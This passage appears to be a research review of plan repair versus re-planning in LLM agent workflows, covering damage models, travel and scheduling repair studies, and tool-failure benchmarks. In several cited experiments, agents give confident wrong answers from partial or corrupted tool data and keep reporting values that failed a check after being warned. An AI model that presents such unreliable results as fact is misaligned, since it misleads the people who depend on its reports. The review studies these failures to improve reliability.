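In 2006, Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina introduced plan stability, which measures how much a new plan differs from the old one by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. In one set of test problems, repairing the old plan changed 8.9% of the actions in its first step, while planning from scratch changed 66.0%. The advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem. Fox and colleagues argued that stability is valuable in itself because observers and cooperating agents rely on a plan being predictable.

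The argument applies to parallel workers. Suppose workers are extracting figures for A and C when B's search fails. A new plan organized by topic may be as good as the old one, but it makes their half-finished work useless. Changing only B's part of the plan lets them continue.

### How far the damage from one step spreads

When a subtask fails, everything that depends on it, directly or through other subtasks, needs at least another look. If $r(a)$ subtasks lie downstream of subtask $a$, the damage from $a$ covers $1 + r(a)$ subtasks. Tewari assumes that each of the $n$ subtasks is equally likely to be the one that breaks, so the expected damage is

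$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a}\bigl(1 + r(a)\bigr) = 1 + \frac{R}{n},$$

where $R$ is the number of ordered pairs of subtasks joined by a path of dependencies.

In the supplier report, each search has three subtasks downstream (its extraction, the comparison and the report), each extraction has two, and the comparison has one. That makes $R = 9 + 6 + 1 = 16$, so the expected damage is $1 + 16/8 = 3$ of the 8 subtasks. If every subtask depended on all the earlier ones, $R$ would be 28 and the expected damage 4.5 subtasks, which Tewari proves is the worst possible for a plan of this size. With ten suppliers instead of three, the plan has 22 subtasks and the expected damage is 3.3 subtasks, compared with 11.5 if each depended on all the earlier ones.

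Expected damage depends on which subtasks can use each other's results, not on the order in which they run. An agent that does the eight subtasks one at a time in separate contexts still has an expected damage of 3. A step-by-step agent whose every action can draw on its whole history has one closer to 4.5, because a bad result for supplier A may have influenced the search for C.

Tewari concludes that parallel plans are easier to repair. In a long plan made of $w$ separate chains, it takes roughly $w$ times as many broken steps to damage a given share of the plan as in a serial plan of the same length.

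The formula overstates the damage when a substitute does the same job. For example, if B's price list turns up at another address, the extraction can go ahead as planned. The formula understates the damage when the graph lacks an arrow. If B quotes "A's list price plus 8%", the true expected damage is 3.25. When several subtasks fail at once, the sum of their individual figures is only an upper limit, because the damage overlaps. For three failed searches, the sum is 12 damaged subtasks, but the plan has only 8.

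It also counts subtasks rather than minutes. Fixing a wrong extraction takes 3 minutes if the orchestrator catches it at once, but 12 if the mistake is found after the report is finished, because the comparison and the report have to run again too.

### Tewari's threshold rule

Tewari uses the damage to decide between repair, a new plan and giving up. Let $d$ be the damaged share of the plan. The three choices are worth

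$$\begin{aligned} U_{\text{repair}} &= V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma\,\delta_R(d)\,n, \\ U_{\text{new plan}} &= V - c_P - \sigma\,\delta_P\,n, \\ U_{\text{give up}} &= W. \end{aligned}$$

$V$ is the value of the best plan still available after the failure. $\Delta(d)$ is the quality lost by patching the old plan instead of finding that best plan, and $c_R(d)$ and $c_P$ are the costs of repairing and of planning afresh. The $\delta$ terms measure how much each response changes the plan, per step. The stability price $\sigma$ is the loss each change causes to the people and agents relying on the old plan. $W$ is the value of the fallback, such as handing the task to a person.

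The rule assumes that the cost of a repair, the quality it loses and the number of steps it changes all start at zero and grow with the damage. It also assumes that a repair never changes more than a new plan would, and that repairing a completely ruined plan is no better than starting again. The value of repair then falls steadily as $d$ rises, while the value of a new plan stays the same, so the two can cross at most once, at a threshold $d^*$. The agent should repair below $d^*$ and write a new plan above it, unless a new plan is worth less than the fallback. In that case, it should repair for as long as a repair beats the fallback, and otherwise give up.

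In Tewari's main example, a 30-step plan is worth 40 units. Making a new plan costs 3 units and changes 80% of the steps ($\delta_P = 0.8$). When a fraction $d$ of the plan is damaged, repairing it costs $6d^{1.2}$ units, loses $8d^{1.5}$ in quality and changes a fraction $\delta_R = 0.25d$ of the steps. If nobody else relies on the plan ($\sigma = 0$), a new plan is better than repair once the damage exceeds about 32%. If each changed step costs others 0.25 units ($\sigma = 0.25$), this threshold rises to about 65%. When $\sigma$ is above 0.67, repair is better however bad the damage is.

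If $\sigma$ is zero, the threshold drops towards zero as the resources needed to write a new plan do, and the agent should write a new plan at nearly every disturbance. If small repairs also take almost no resources, it may still patch small damage. The only other reason to keep an old plan is that people or other agents depend on it. Tewari therefore advises developers to explicitly penalize the agent for each step it changes, since otherwise it will keep rewriting plans that people have approved or other agents are working from.

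In the model, measuring the damage before choosing helps only if the result could change the choice. Suppose that, in the same example with $\sigma = 0$, the damage is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. A new plan is worth 37 units either way, and it is the best choice for an agent that can't tell which case it faces. An agent that measures first can repair the old plan when the damage is 10% and make a new one when it is 60%, which yields about 38.2 units on average. Measuring is therefore worthwhile if it uses up less than 1.2 units. If the damage were either 50% or 80%, a new plan would be best in both cases, so measuring would add nothing.

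In an extension to repeated failures, Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan a little harder to work with. Under this assumption, an agent should tolerate small mismatches, repair larger ones, and write a new plan once the accumulated repairs make the old one more work than starting again. The assumption would not hold for a repair that made the plan tidier.

These results come from a model that Tewari did not test on deployed agents. A separate program evaluated the equations about 1.6 million times and found no violations, which checks the mathematics but not the assumptions. A developer can learn $\Delta$ only by running both a repair and a new plan on the same failure, and has to choose $\sigma$ by judgment. Tewari is affiliated with an investment firm that focuses on AI.

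### Disrupted travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in practice. Each case began with a valid itinerary that the traveller had accepted. Then a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable, and the system had to produce a valid new itinerary or recognise that none existed. Of the 500 cases with one disruption, 125 had no solution because the traveller had insisted on the lost hotel. Another 200 cases, all solvable, had two or three disruptions at once.

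For full re-planning, a language model extracted the requirements from the traveller's request, and a solver searched for a valid itinerary without using the old one. For repair, a classical planner called IPyHOPPER, which used no language model, arranged the old itinerary as a hierarchy of tasks and replaced the small part that contained the lost booking. If that didn't work, it moved up the hierarchy and replaced a larger part. In the third method, a language model edited the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items. The ranges in the table cover Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

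| Method | One disruption: success | Average edits | Several disruptions: success | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-planning | 84.6% to 97.0% | 6.6 | 84.0% to 93.0% | 9.0 |
| Repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| Editing by a language model | 67.0% to 88.6% | 1.0 | 67.0% to 75.5% | 2.2 |

With one disruption, the best re-planning set-up and the repair program performed almost equally well, at 485 and 484 cases out of 500. But re-planning changed between six and seven bookings, while the repair program changed one. A traveller whose flight is cancelled would presumably prefer to keep their hotel booking.

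With several disruptions, re-planning with Gemini solved 186 of 200 cases, while repair solved 178. This fits Tewari's rule, since more disruptions mean more damage. With DeepSeek or Qwen, however, re-planning did worse than repair. The repair program usually finished in about two seconds, but 12 of its 22 failures came from reaching the five-minute limit.

The language model that edited the itinerary made as few changes as the repair program, but it failed more often and used the most tokens. For each case with one disruption, it used about 19,000 to 24,000 tokens, compared with 900 to 1,400 for re-planning. When the model was Gemini, it solved only 19 of the 50 cases in which a flight, a hotel and an attraction were all lost.

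The edit counts overstate the difference between the two approaches. The solver had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, so it could replace a hotel that was still available. A re-planner designed to keep old bookings where possible would probably change less. Yuan and colleagues also caution that the methods differed in feedback, budgets and the alternatives they could consider, so the results can't be attributed to the scope of the revision alone.

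### Faulty plans

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers damaged 200 correct dependency graphs in known ways to produce 1,150 faulty ones, each with written feedback describing the fix. GPT-4o then either read and rewrote the whole plan, or received and rewrote only the part that needed fixing, while the inputs and outputs connecting that part to the rest stayed fixed. In a variant of the partial method, GPT-4o saw the whole plan but still rewrote only that part.

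For the faulty plans that came from school mathematics problems, He and colleagues ran the revised plans and checked the answers:

| Fix needed | Whole plan rewritten | Part rewritten | Part rewritten, whole plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Change a step's description | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Change a step's agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
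| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

Almost all of the gap between the partial and full rewrites comes from two fixes, adding steps and merging parallel ones. Both change how the rewritten part connects to the rest of the plan, and a model that sees only that part can't get those connections right. Letting it change the connections without seeing the rest made results worse, with an average of 18.7%. For the other three fixes, the partial rewrite did about as well as the full one.

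The conflict between Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because the two studies mean different things by working on the whole plan. The solver in the travel study ignored the old itinerary and kept only 57% to 65% of it. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o was given the old plan and left at least 97% of the steps outside the damaged part unchanged. Their "global revision" is therefore close to a repair by a planner that can see the whole plan.

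The itineraries were also sound until something outside them changed, whereas the plans in the other study were wrong from the start. The repair program had exact information about which bookings were gone and, unlike the partial rewrite, could try a larger repair when a small one failed.

He and colleagues also tested both methods on 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written on its own, with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, giving feedback in place of a person. Based on their percentages, revising the whole plan fixed 20 plans and partial revision fixed 1. Partial revision also required GPT-5.4 to find the faulty part, and the faults often ran through the whole plan, with steps connected wrongly in several places. Newer planners make such mistakes less often; GPT-5-mini wrote 5 faulty plans out of 200.

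Together, the studies support showing the planner the whole plan and asking it to change as little as possible. In the supplier report, the missing price for B is a local problem that repairing one lane can fix. The currencies are mixed because the plan didn't specify which one to use. A planner shown only the comparison might convert the prices there, if it noticed the problem, but a planner shown the whole graph could correct the instructions for all three extractions.

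### Starting small and widening the repair

A system doesn't have to settle on one response in advance. It can correct a single step first and touch the rest of the plan only if that fails. Sun and colleagues tested this order on 30 open-source multi-agent applications with 300 tasks each, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also ran versions of their system with one kind of repair switched off:

| What the system could do | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) |
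|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% | 318 |
| Correct single steps | 52.5% | 326 |
| Change the unfinished plan | 69.2% | 451 |
| Both | 84.8% | 375 |

Combining corrections to single steps with changes to the plan was better and cheaper than changing the plan alone, presumably because many problems needed only a small correction. Correcting single steps alone was worse than making no repairs, possibly because the system stopped work it had flagged as faulty and then had no way to supply what was missing. Even the system with both kinds of repair failed 431 tasks that the unmodified applications had solved.

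Sun and colleagues also tried a rollback method, which restores a saved state from before the failure and reruns everything from that point. It solved 58.2% of the tasks, practically the same as no repair, and used about 36% more tokens. Rerunning the old plan doesn't add a step it lacked.

Some of the largest gains came from applications that failed almost every time for the same reason. A stock-analysis application's success rate rose from 3% to 99% because its reports had lacked a required volatility figure, which the repair could calculate from prices that were already there. On applications built with the LangGraph framework, having the agents criticise their failed attempt and try again did better than the repair, at 86% against 77%. Some of the token counts are estimates.

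### Undoing completed work

So far, discarding a result has meant deleting some text, but work that has changed something outside the system, such as a booking or a payment, is harder to undo. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a method for databases called the saga, which divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each transaction $T_i$ with a compensating action $C_i$ that cancels its effect. If $T_{k+1}$ fails after $T_1, \dots, T_k$ have completed, the system runs $C_k, \dots, C_1$ in that order, so that it never cancels a step while a later one still relies on it.

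*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. In its example, agents book the flights, hotels and train for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The system saves the state of the bookings, a log of every operation with the reasons for it and how to cancel it, and the dependencies between operations. When something fails, the system uses the dependencies to find the affected bookings, cancels them in reverse order, checks that the records are consistent, and re-plans the affected part. If no automatic plan meets the traveller's constraints, the task goes back to a person. Language models write the compensating actions, which programmers traditionally had to write for each application.

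The log also keeps a re-planner from rewriting the past. In one of the test problems, Pat drives to Boston airport to collect two wedding guests, arriving at 12:40. At 1:00 an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which Pat leaves for the airport at 1:05. SagaLLM's records would show that the car had already left the airport at 12:50. If $T_{\text{elapsed}}$ minutes of a journey are over and the rest takes $M$ times as long, the new travel time is

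$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{elapsed}} + M\,(T_{\text{total}} - T_{\text{elapsed}}).$$

If the guests are 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive to the wedding venue, this gives a total of $10 + 3 \times 30 = 100$ minutes, so they arrive at 2:30, half an hour before the photographs. A more precise estimate depends on whether the car has already passed the accident.

Chang and Geng present four such problems as worked cases, two of them with a disruption. The cases illustrate what the records are for, but Chang and Geng don't report how often the system recovers. They tested four models in March 2025, and current models may avoid some of the mistakes. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the four, found a workable schedule for the traffic problem without SagaLLM.

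*ALAS* (Geng and Chang, 2025) describes a system that repairs the smallest affected part of a plan, has a separate checker review the result, and widens the repair if the result fails. If the repair takes too many resources, the system recalculates the whole plan. The planner also marks each dependency with what a repair may change: the timing, the order, the machine or person assigned, or nothing.

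ALAS was tested on job-shop scheduling, where several jobs have to pass through a set of machines and each machine handles one job at a time. In one worked example, a machine breaks down for 3 time units. Local repair delays only the operations affected by the breakdown, and the schedule lengthens by the same 3 units, from 19 to 22.

The headline result is a success rate of 83.7%, but this figure takes the best-performing version of ALAS for each set of problems. For one model at a time, the picture is different:

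| Model | Alone | With ALAS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Only Claude improved. These rates count any result as a success, and they come from planning without disruptions, so they don't test repair. In a separate experiment, removing the repair step lowered GPT-4o's "optimal rate" from 98.1% to 45.4%. The "optimal rate" can't be the share of all problems solved optimally, because ALAS with GPT-4o produced a result for only two-thirds of them.

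ALAS includes a useful safeguard for retries. If an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and a retry may pay twice. ALAS gives each action an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the action is repeated, so the system can recognise a repeat and avoid carrying out the action twice. Its checker also requires a limit on the number of retries.

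Compensation doesn't always restore the earlier state. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and once someone has read an email, the agent can at most send a correction, which is a new action with effects of its own. Tewari's damage formula doesn't count such effects, because it stops at the last subtask in the graph. Irreversible actions are therefore safest at the end of the plan, after every check that could change the result. CoAgent, described earlier, follows a similar rule for payments and emails.

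In the supplier report, the steps before delivery just read documents and write drafts, so repairing them takes only time and tokens. Once the purchasing manager has received a report that ranks C first because of the mixed currencies, the system can still recalculate the ranking in a few minutes, but it also has to send the manager a correction. If the manager has already ordered from C, only a person can decide whether to cancel.

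## Whether re-planning makes agent workflows reliable

The case for re-planning starts from the fact that agents make mistakes. The 66% success rate calculated earlier for the supplier report assumes that nothing corrects a failed step. An agent that notices its failures and changes its plan should finish far more often. For re-planning to make workflows reliable in this way, several things have to be true:

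- The agent, or the program around it, notices the failure.
- It locates the cause.
- A workable alternative exists.
- The model finds that alternative and carries it out.
- The improvement comes from the new plan and not merely from having another attempt.

If only the last condition fails, the workflow is still more reliable, but a plain retry would have achieved the same for less money.

### How much recovery adds

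Suppose a step succeeds with probability $p$, the system notices a failed step with probability $d$, and one new attempt after a noticed failure succeeds with probability $r$. The chance that all $n$ steps end up correct is

$$P = \bigl[\,p + (1-p)\,d\,r\,\bigr]^n .$$

For the eight steps of the supplier report, with $p = 0.95$:

| Failures noticed | New attempt succeeds | Whole report correct |
|---|---|---|
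| None | | 66% |
| 30% | 95% | 75% |
| 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 80% | 95% | 91% |
| All | 95% | 98% |

Because $d$ and $r$ are multiplied together, a system that detects most failures but repairs them badly does about as well as one that detects few but repairs them well.

Allowing more attempts helps little, because a system that retries until a result passes its check still accepts the mistakes that the check misses. With 80% of failures noticed, unlimited attempts raise the success rate only from 91% to 92%, and with 30% noticed it stays at 75%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses this kind of loop, which can fail by running out of attempts or by accepting a wrong result. If attempts are independent, the number needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But for an eight-step workflow to succeed 95% of the time, the chance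 of accepting a wrong result must stay below about 0.6% per step.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. In an experiment described below, agents reported a problem with 27% of successful calls. If the check rejects correct results at that rate, each rejection replaces a correct result with a new attempt that fails 5% of the time, and the 91% falls to 82%.

### Whether agents notice failures

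Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models (versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning) worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as trading shares or booking travel with simulated tools. In most runs, the program around the agent injected one fault. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter because its name had changed, or returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. Another language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

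Agents reported a problem in 91% of runs with an error message and 59% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported one in 27% of runs where the call had succeeded, so in some of the 59% they may have been generally suspicious and happened to be right.

The effect of silent failures on success is much larger in ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*. It has 400 tasks whose steps form dependency graphs, with 270 simulated tools. During each test run, the program makes a chosen tool fail in one of four ways. The failure is either visible (an error message) or silent, and it either affects only the first call or lasts for the whole run. In the table, the second figure in each pair is the success rate when the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail:

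| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 71% | 70% |
| Visible, temporary | 49% → 76% | 60% → 65% | 68% → 71% |
| Visible, permanent | 27% → 40% | 30% → 43% | 35% → 47% |
| Silent, temporary | 6% → 28% | 7% → 43% | 12% → 26% |
| Silent, permanent | 6% → 25% | 9% → 34% | 10% → 20% |

Calling the tool again fixes a temporary silent failure, but without the warning, Sonnet succeeded on only 6% of these tasks, mostly because it didn't notice that anything was wrong. Zhu and colleagues had a model generate errors that common sense could detect, such as Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, or a confirmed booking without a booking number. In the supplier report, it would be much harder to spot the price of a box of twelve recorded as the price of one unit.

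In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving real files and databases and made tools fail in nine ways. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. In the 2,100 runs with a fault, agents answered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and gave a confident wrong answer 6% to 26% of the time. In most of the remaining runs, they reported that they couldn't get the data.

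Partial data led to the most wrong answers, at 38%. In 91% of the runs with partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad results on first contact and bases its answer on them. Re-planning can't help in such a run because nothing triggers it.

### Warnings, permission to stop and enforced checks

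Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor prompting solves the problem, but prompting did help in their experiments. The warning brought Sonnet's success under temporary visible errors almost back to its normal level. It also raised Sonnet's success under silent failures more than fourfold, though to no more than 28%.

Part of the gain has little to do with re-planning. On tasks with no alternative route, an agent facing a permanent failure succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem. The standard prompt doesn't mention this and tells the agent to complete every part of the task, whereas the warning tells it to stop if no tool can do a required step. With the warning, Gemini's success on these tasks rose from 9% to 60% when the permanent error was visible and from 5% to 54% when it was silent, possibly just because the warning made clear what counted as success.

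Stopping can't explain the gains on tasks where another tool could do the same job, because stopping counts as failure there. On those tasks, the warning raised Sonnet's success from 7% to 48% when a tool failed silently and permanently, so it must have made Sonnet check the results more critically and switch tools.

Kraishan had less success with a prompt. Adding a sentence that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result changed the rate at which it noticed errors by 0.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with extended reasoning. Both changes were within chance. The ToolMaze warning was more detailed and its errors were more blatant, which probably explains most of the difference, since a request to check doesn't help much when nothing in the result looks wrong.

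In such cases, the system needs evidence from outside the result. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) obtain it in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* by sending the tool a few more queries. Suppose supplier A's catalogue has 400 parts and a tool reports how many are in stock. A second query can request the number not in stock, and the two counts should add up to 400. If the tool ignores the filter, it returns 400 for both, and the sum of 800 exposes the fault. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research services could return a plausible wrong answer to a slightly faulty request, with counts up to 691 times too large.

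They then tested how agents use this evidence. Without any guard, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74% of runs with a silent fault. Warning them that the result had failed the check lowered this only to 70%. The agents noticed the warning, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and they mentioned it in 40% of their wrong answers, but they usually reported the count anyway.

Telling agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning to 18% on average, with a range of 0% to 59% across models. This permission had almost no effect when agents did not see the check's evidence. When the program around the agent withheld any number that failed the check, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. Three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, behaved much like the open models, giving wrong answers in 70% of runs without this guard and 0.5% with it.

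The formula above assumes that agents retry after noticing a failure, but these agents often went ahead with the bad result. The guard also prevents wrong answers without producing many right ones, because the agent usually reports that it can't determine the count. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of tasks have a fault, the guarded agents answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 25% wrong without a guard. For the supplier report, this would mean fewer false rankings but more reports with a missing price.

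Other checks do raise the share of completed tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) placed fixed rules between an agent and the tools of a simulated airline. The rules reject any booking change that violates the airline's policy, so the agent gets an error it can respond to instead of making a mistake unnoticed. The success rate with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%.

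Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model to monitor the agent for signs of trouble, and ordinary code to check the final answer against the tool results. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56%, and confident wrong ones fell from 17% to 11%. An earlier version used a language model to reject fabricated answers. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

### Finding the cause

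Once the system knows that something is wrong, it has to work out what. Guan, Yin and Shen (2026), in *ParaRecover*, tested this with 10,626 cases. In each, the model receives a partly executed dependency graph and the latest tool results, which contain at least one of 14 types of mistake, such as a missing dependency, the wrong tool or an invalid argument. The model has to explain what went wrong and write a corrected graph. A language model then scores the diagnosis and the revision. The workflow also continues from the corrected graph to see whether it completes the task within a limited number of steps. These are the results on the easier cases, in which the mistake occurred in the latest round:

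| Model | Tasks completed | Diagnosis (0 to 100) | Revision (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 46 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 82 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 62 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 79 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 72 | 58 |

DeepSeek's revisions scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o mini's, but it completed only 5 percentage points more tasks. Either most of the mistakes in the revisions were harmless, or the agents corrected them in later rounds. Either way, the quality of a single revision had little effect on whether the agents eventually finished the task in this simulated environment.

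The revision score also penalises unnecessary changes and steps. One of its five parts divides the smallest possible number of rounds by the number the agent took, counting failures as zero. A small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.365 on this part and completed 92% of the tasks, which suggests that its successful runs typically took around two and a half times as many rounds as necessary. A user may not mind if the extra rounds only use more tokens, but they matter more if the agent sends emails or books flights during them.

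People also scored 400 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The average was 0.57 for finding the root cause rather than a symptom, 0.53 for identifying which later steps the failure had affected, and only 0.24 for repairing everything connected with the failure. In the supplier report, an agent with this last weakness would correct supplier A's price but leave the old ranking in the comparison. Redundant tool calls were the hardest mistakes to diagnose because they cause no error.

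The scoring model gave exactly the same mark as people 81% of the time. It was a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was also among the models tested, but using GPT-4o as the judge barely changed the scores.

### Whether another route exists and the agent takes it

If supplier B has never published its prices and no reseller lists them, no plan will find them. The ToolMaze tasks make it possible to see how much the available alternatives matter. With the warning in the prompt and a permanent visible error, Zhu and colleagues report these success rates for Sonnet:

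| Alternatives in the task | No failure | Permanent visible error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent should stop) | 86% | 21% |
| A direct substitute for one step | 78% | 70% |
| Several interacting routes | 79% | 35% |
| Several branches with their own alternatives | 62% | 32% |

Sonnet nearly always succeeded when it only had to swap one tool for another, a small change like those in the previous section. When it had to choose among multi-step routes, which is closer to re-planning, its success rate fell by more than half. Even with a clear error message, it rarely stopped when it should have.

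In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, each task had another route to the answer. But when agents lacked permission to open a file, they answered correctly in only 7% of runs and reported the problem honestly in 78%. Some of them may have been right not to look for a way around the restriction. When a call failed visibly and the fault was lasting, agents that retried at least three times were right 11% of the time, compared with 45% for those that retried at most once. This doesn't show that retrying itself does harm, because the faults that lead to many retries are probably the hardest to get around.

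Changing course more often doesn't guarantee recovery. In Kraishan's tests, models with extended reasoning changed their next action after a fault about 10 percentage points more often than their ordinary versions, but they noticed faults about 9 points less often, and the two groups recovered equally often. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. This measure is noisy, since two fault-free runs matched only 63% of the time. Only the loss of a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 40%. The measure also misses wrong values that an agent only reads and reports, since they leave the state unchanged.

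ToolMaze includes a recovery rate that combines noticing a failure with responding to it properly, so it can replace $d \times r$ in the formula. With Sonnet's recovery rates, the supplier report would succeed this often:

| Type of failure | Recovery rate, no warning | Whole report correct | Recovery rate, with warning | Whole report correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | 60% | 85% | 91% | 96% |
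| Visible, permanent | 28% | 74% | 39% | 78% |
| Silent, temporary | 5% | 68% | 30% | 75% |
| Silent, permanent | 7% | 68% | 27% | 74% |

From a starting point of 66%, recovery helps a lot when tools fail visibly and briefly, but very little when they fail silently. These figures are probably too optimistic for silent failures in ordinary work, because the ToolMaze errors were easy to recognise. The recovery rate also counts stopping as a success on tasks without alternatives, though stopping wouldn't give the purchasing manager a complete report.

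A better model should recover more often, but it isn't clear how much more. Zhu and colleagues compared six open models and found that models with ten times as many parameters had a success rate 18 percentage points higher when no failures occurred, but a recovery rate only 5 points higher. The six models come from four companies and differ in much more than size, so this comparison is weak evidence about future models. None of the experiments described here includes the strongest models of late 2026.

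### What a second attempt would have achieved

Re-planning gives an agent another chance at the task, which would probably help even without a new plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest branch of a shop. The agent writes a list of subgoals and works through them, while a language model checks whether it has achieved each one. If a subgoal fails after several tries, the agent may write one new plan and either continue from the last successful subgoal or start again.

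One round of re-planning raised success substantially with GPT-5 nano, the main model in the study, but helped little with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new plans matched human-written plans less closely than the originals did. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 61% to 56% for plans in ordinary language, and from 68% to 59% for plans in the planning language PDDL. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the agent had by then explored the website and could write a plan it was able to carry out, even if a person would have written a different one.

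Some of the decline may come from the instructions. An agent that continues from the last successful subgoal has to list only the remaining steps. If the comparison used that shorter list, the finished steps would have counted as missing. The share of missing steps in the PDDL plans did rise, from 2% to 15%.

The study doesn't report what a plain second attempt would have achieved. Even with plans written by people, GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36% of the tasks. If it tried every failed task once more, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would succeed on

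$$0.364 + 0.636 \times 0.364 \approx 60\%$$

of them without any re-planning. At the other extreme, if it always succeeded on the same easy tasks and always failed on the rest, a second attempt would add nothing. The true figure lies somewhere between 36% and 60%, and only repeated runs of the same tasks could show where. Until then, a gain within this range is no proof that the new plan helped.

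A fair control must also specify what stays in the agent's context after a failure. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues that a failed attempt left in the context contaminates the next one, so the two aren't independent. This fits the earlier finding that some models make more mistakes after reading their own errors. But the record of a failed attempt also contains useful information, such as which page of a website has no prices. A good experiment would therefore compare re-planning, retrying in the same context, and starting fresh, all with the same budget.

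The closest thing to such a control is the rollback test by Sun and colleagues in the previous section. Rerunning the old plan did no better than making no repair, while their full repair system did far better, so the gain didn't come from extra attempts alone. However, many of those applications failed for the same reason every time, which favours changing the plan over repeating it. In M1-Parallel's tests of rival plans, by contrast, asking for different plans worked less well than repeating the same prompt.

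Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, gave each response to a failure the same number of attempts and used the newer GPT-5.6 models. They saved the state of 12 failed command-line tasks and, from each state, ran a retry, a check of the current result and a handover to another agent eight times each. Success rates were between 1% and 8%. The model failed to follow the required procedure in 487 of the 864 runs, so the experiment shows little about which response is best.

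On a separate set of planning problems, the selected response succeeded 54% to 83% of the time. Always checking the current result usually did slightly better than choosing the response that worked best in a few trial runs. None of the three responses was to write a new plan, so neither experiment compares re-planning with a retry.

Small differences between these responses are also very hard to detect. Xu and colleagues calculated how many runs are needed to be confident that one response is better than another. They found that 128 runs of each are almost always enough when success rates differ by 40 percentage points, but even 512 are almost never enough when they differ by 6 points. Their test is cautious, but even a simple comparison of two methods on the web study's 104 tasks would detect only differences of roughly 14 percentage points or more.
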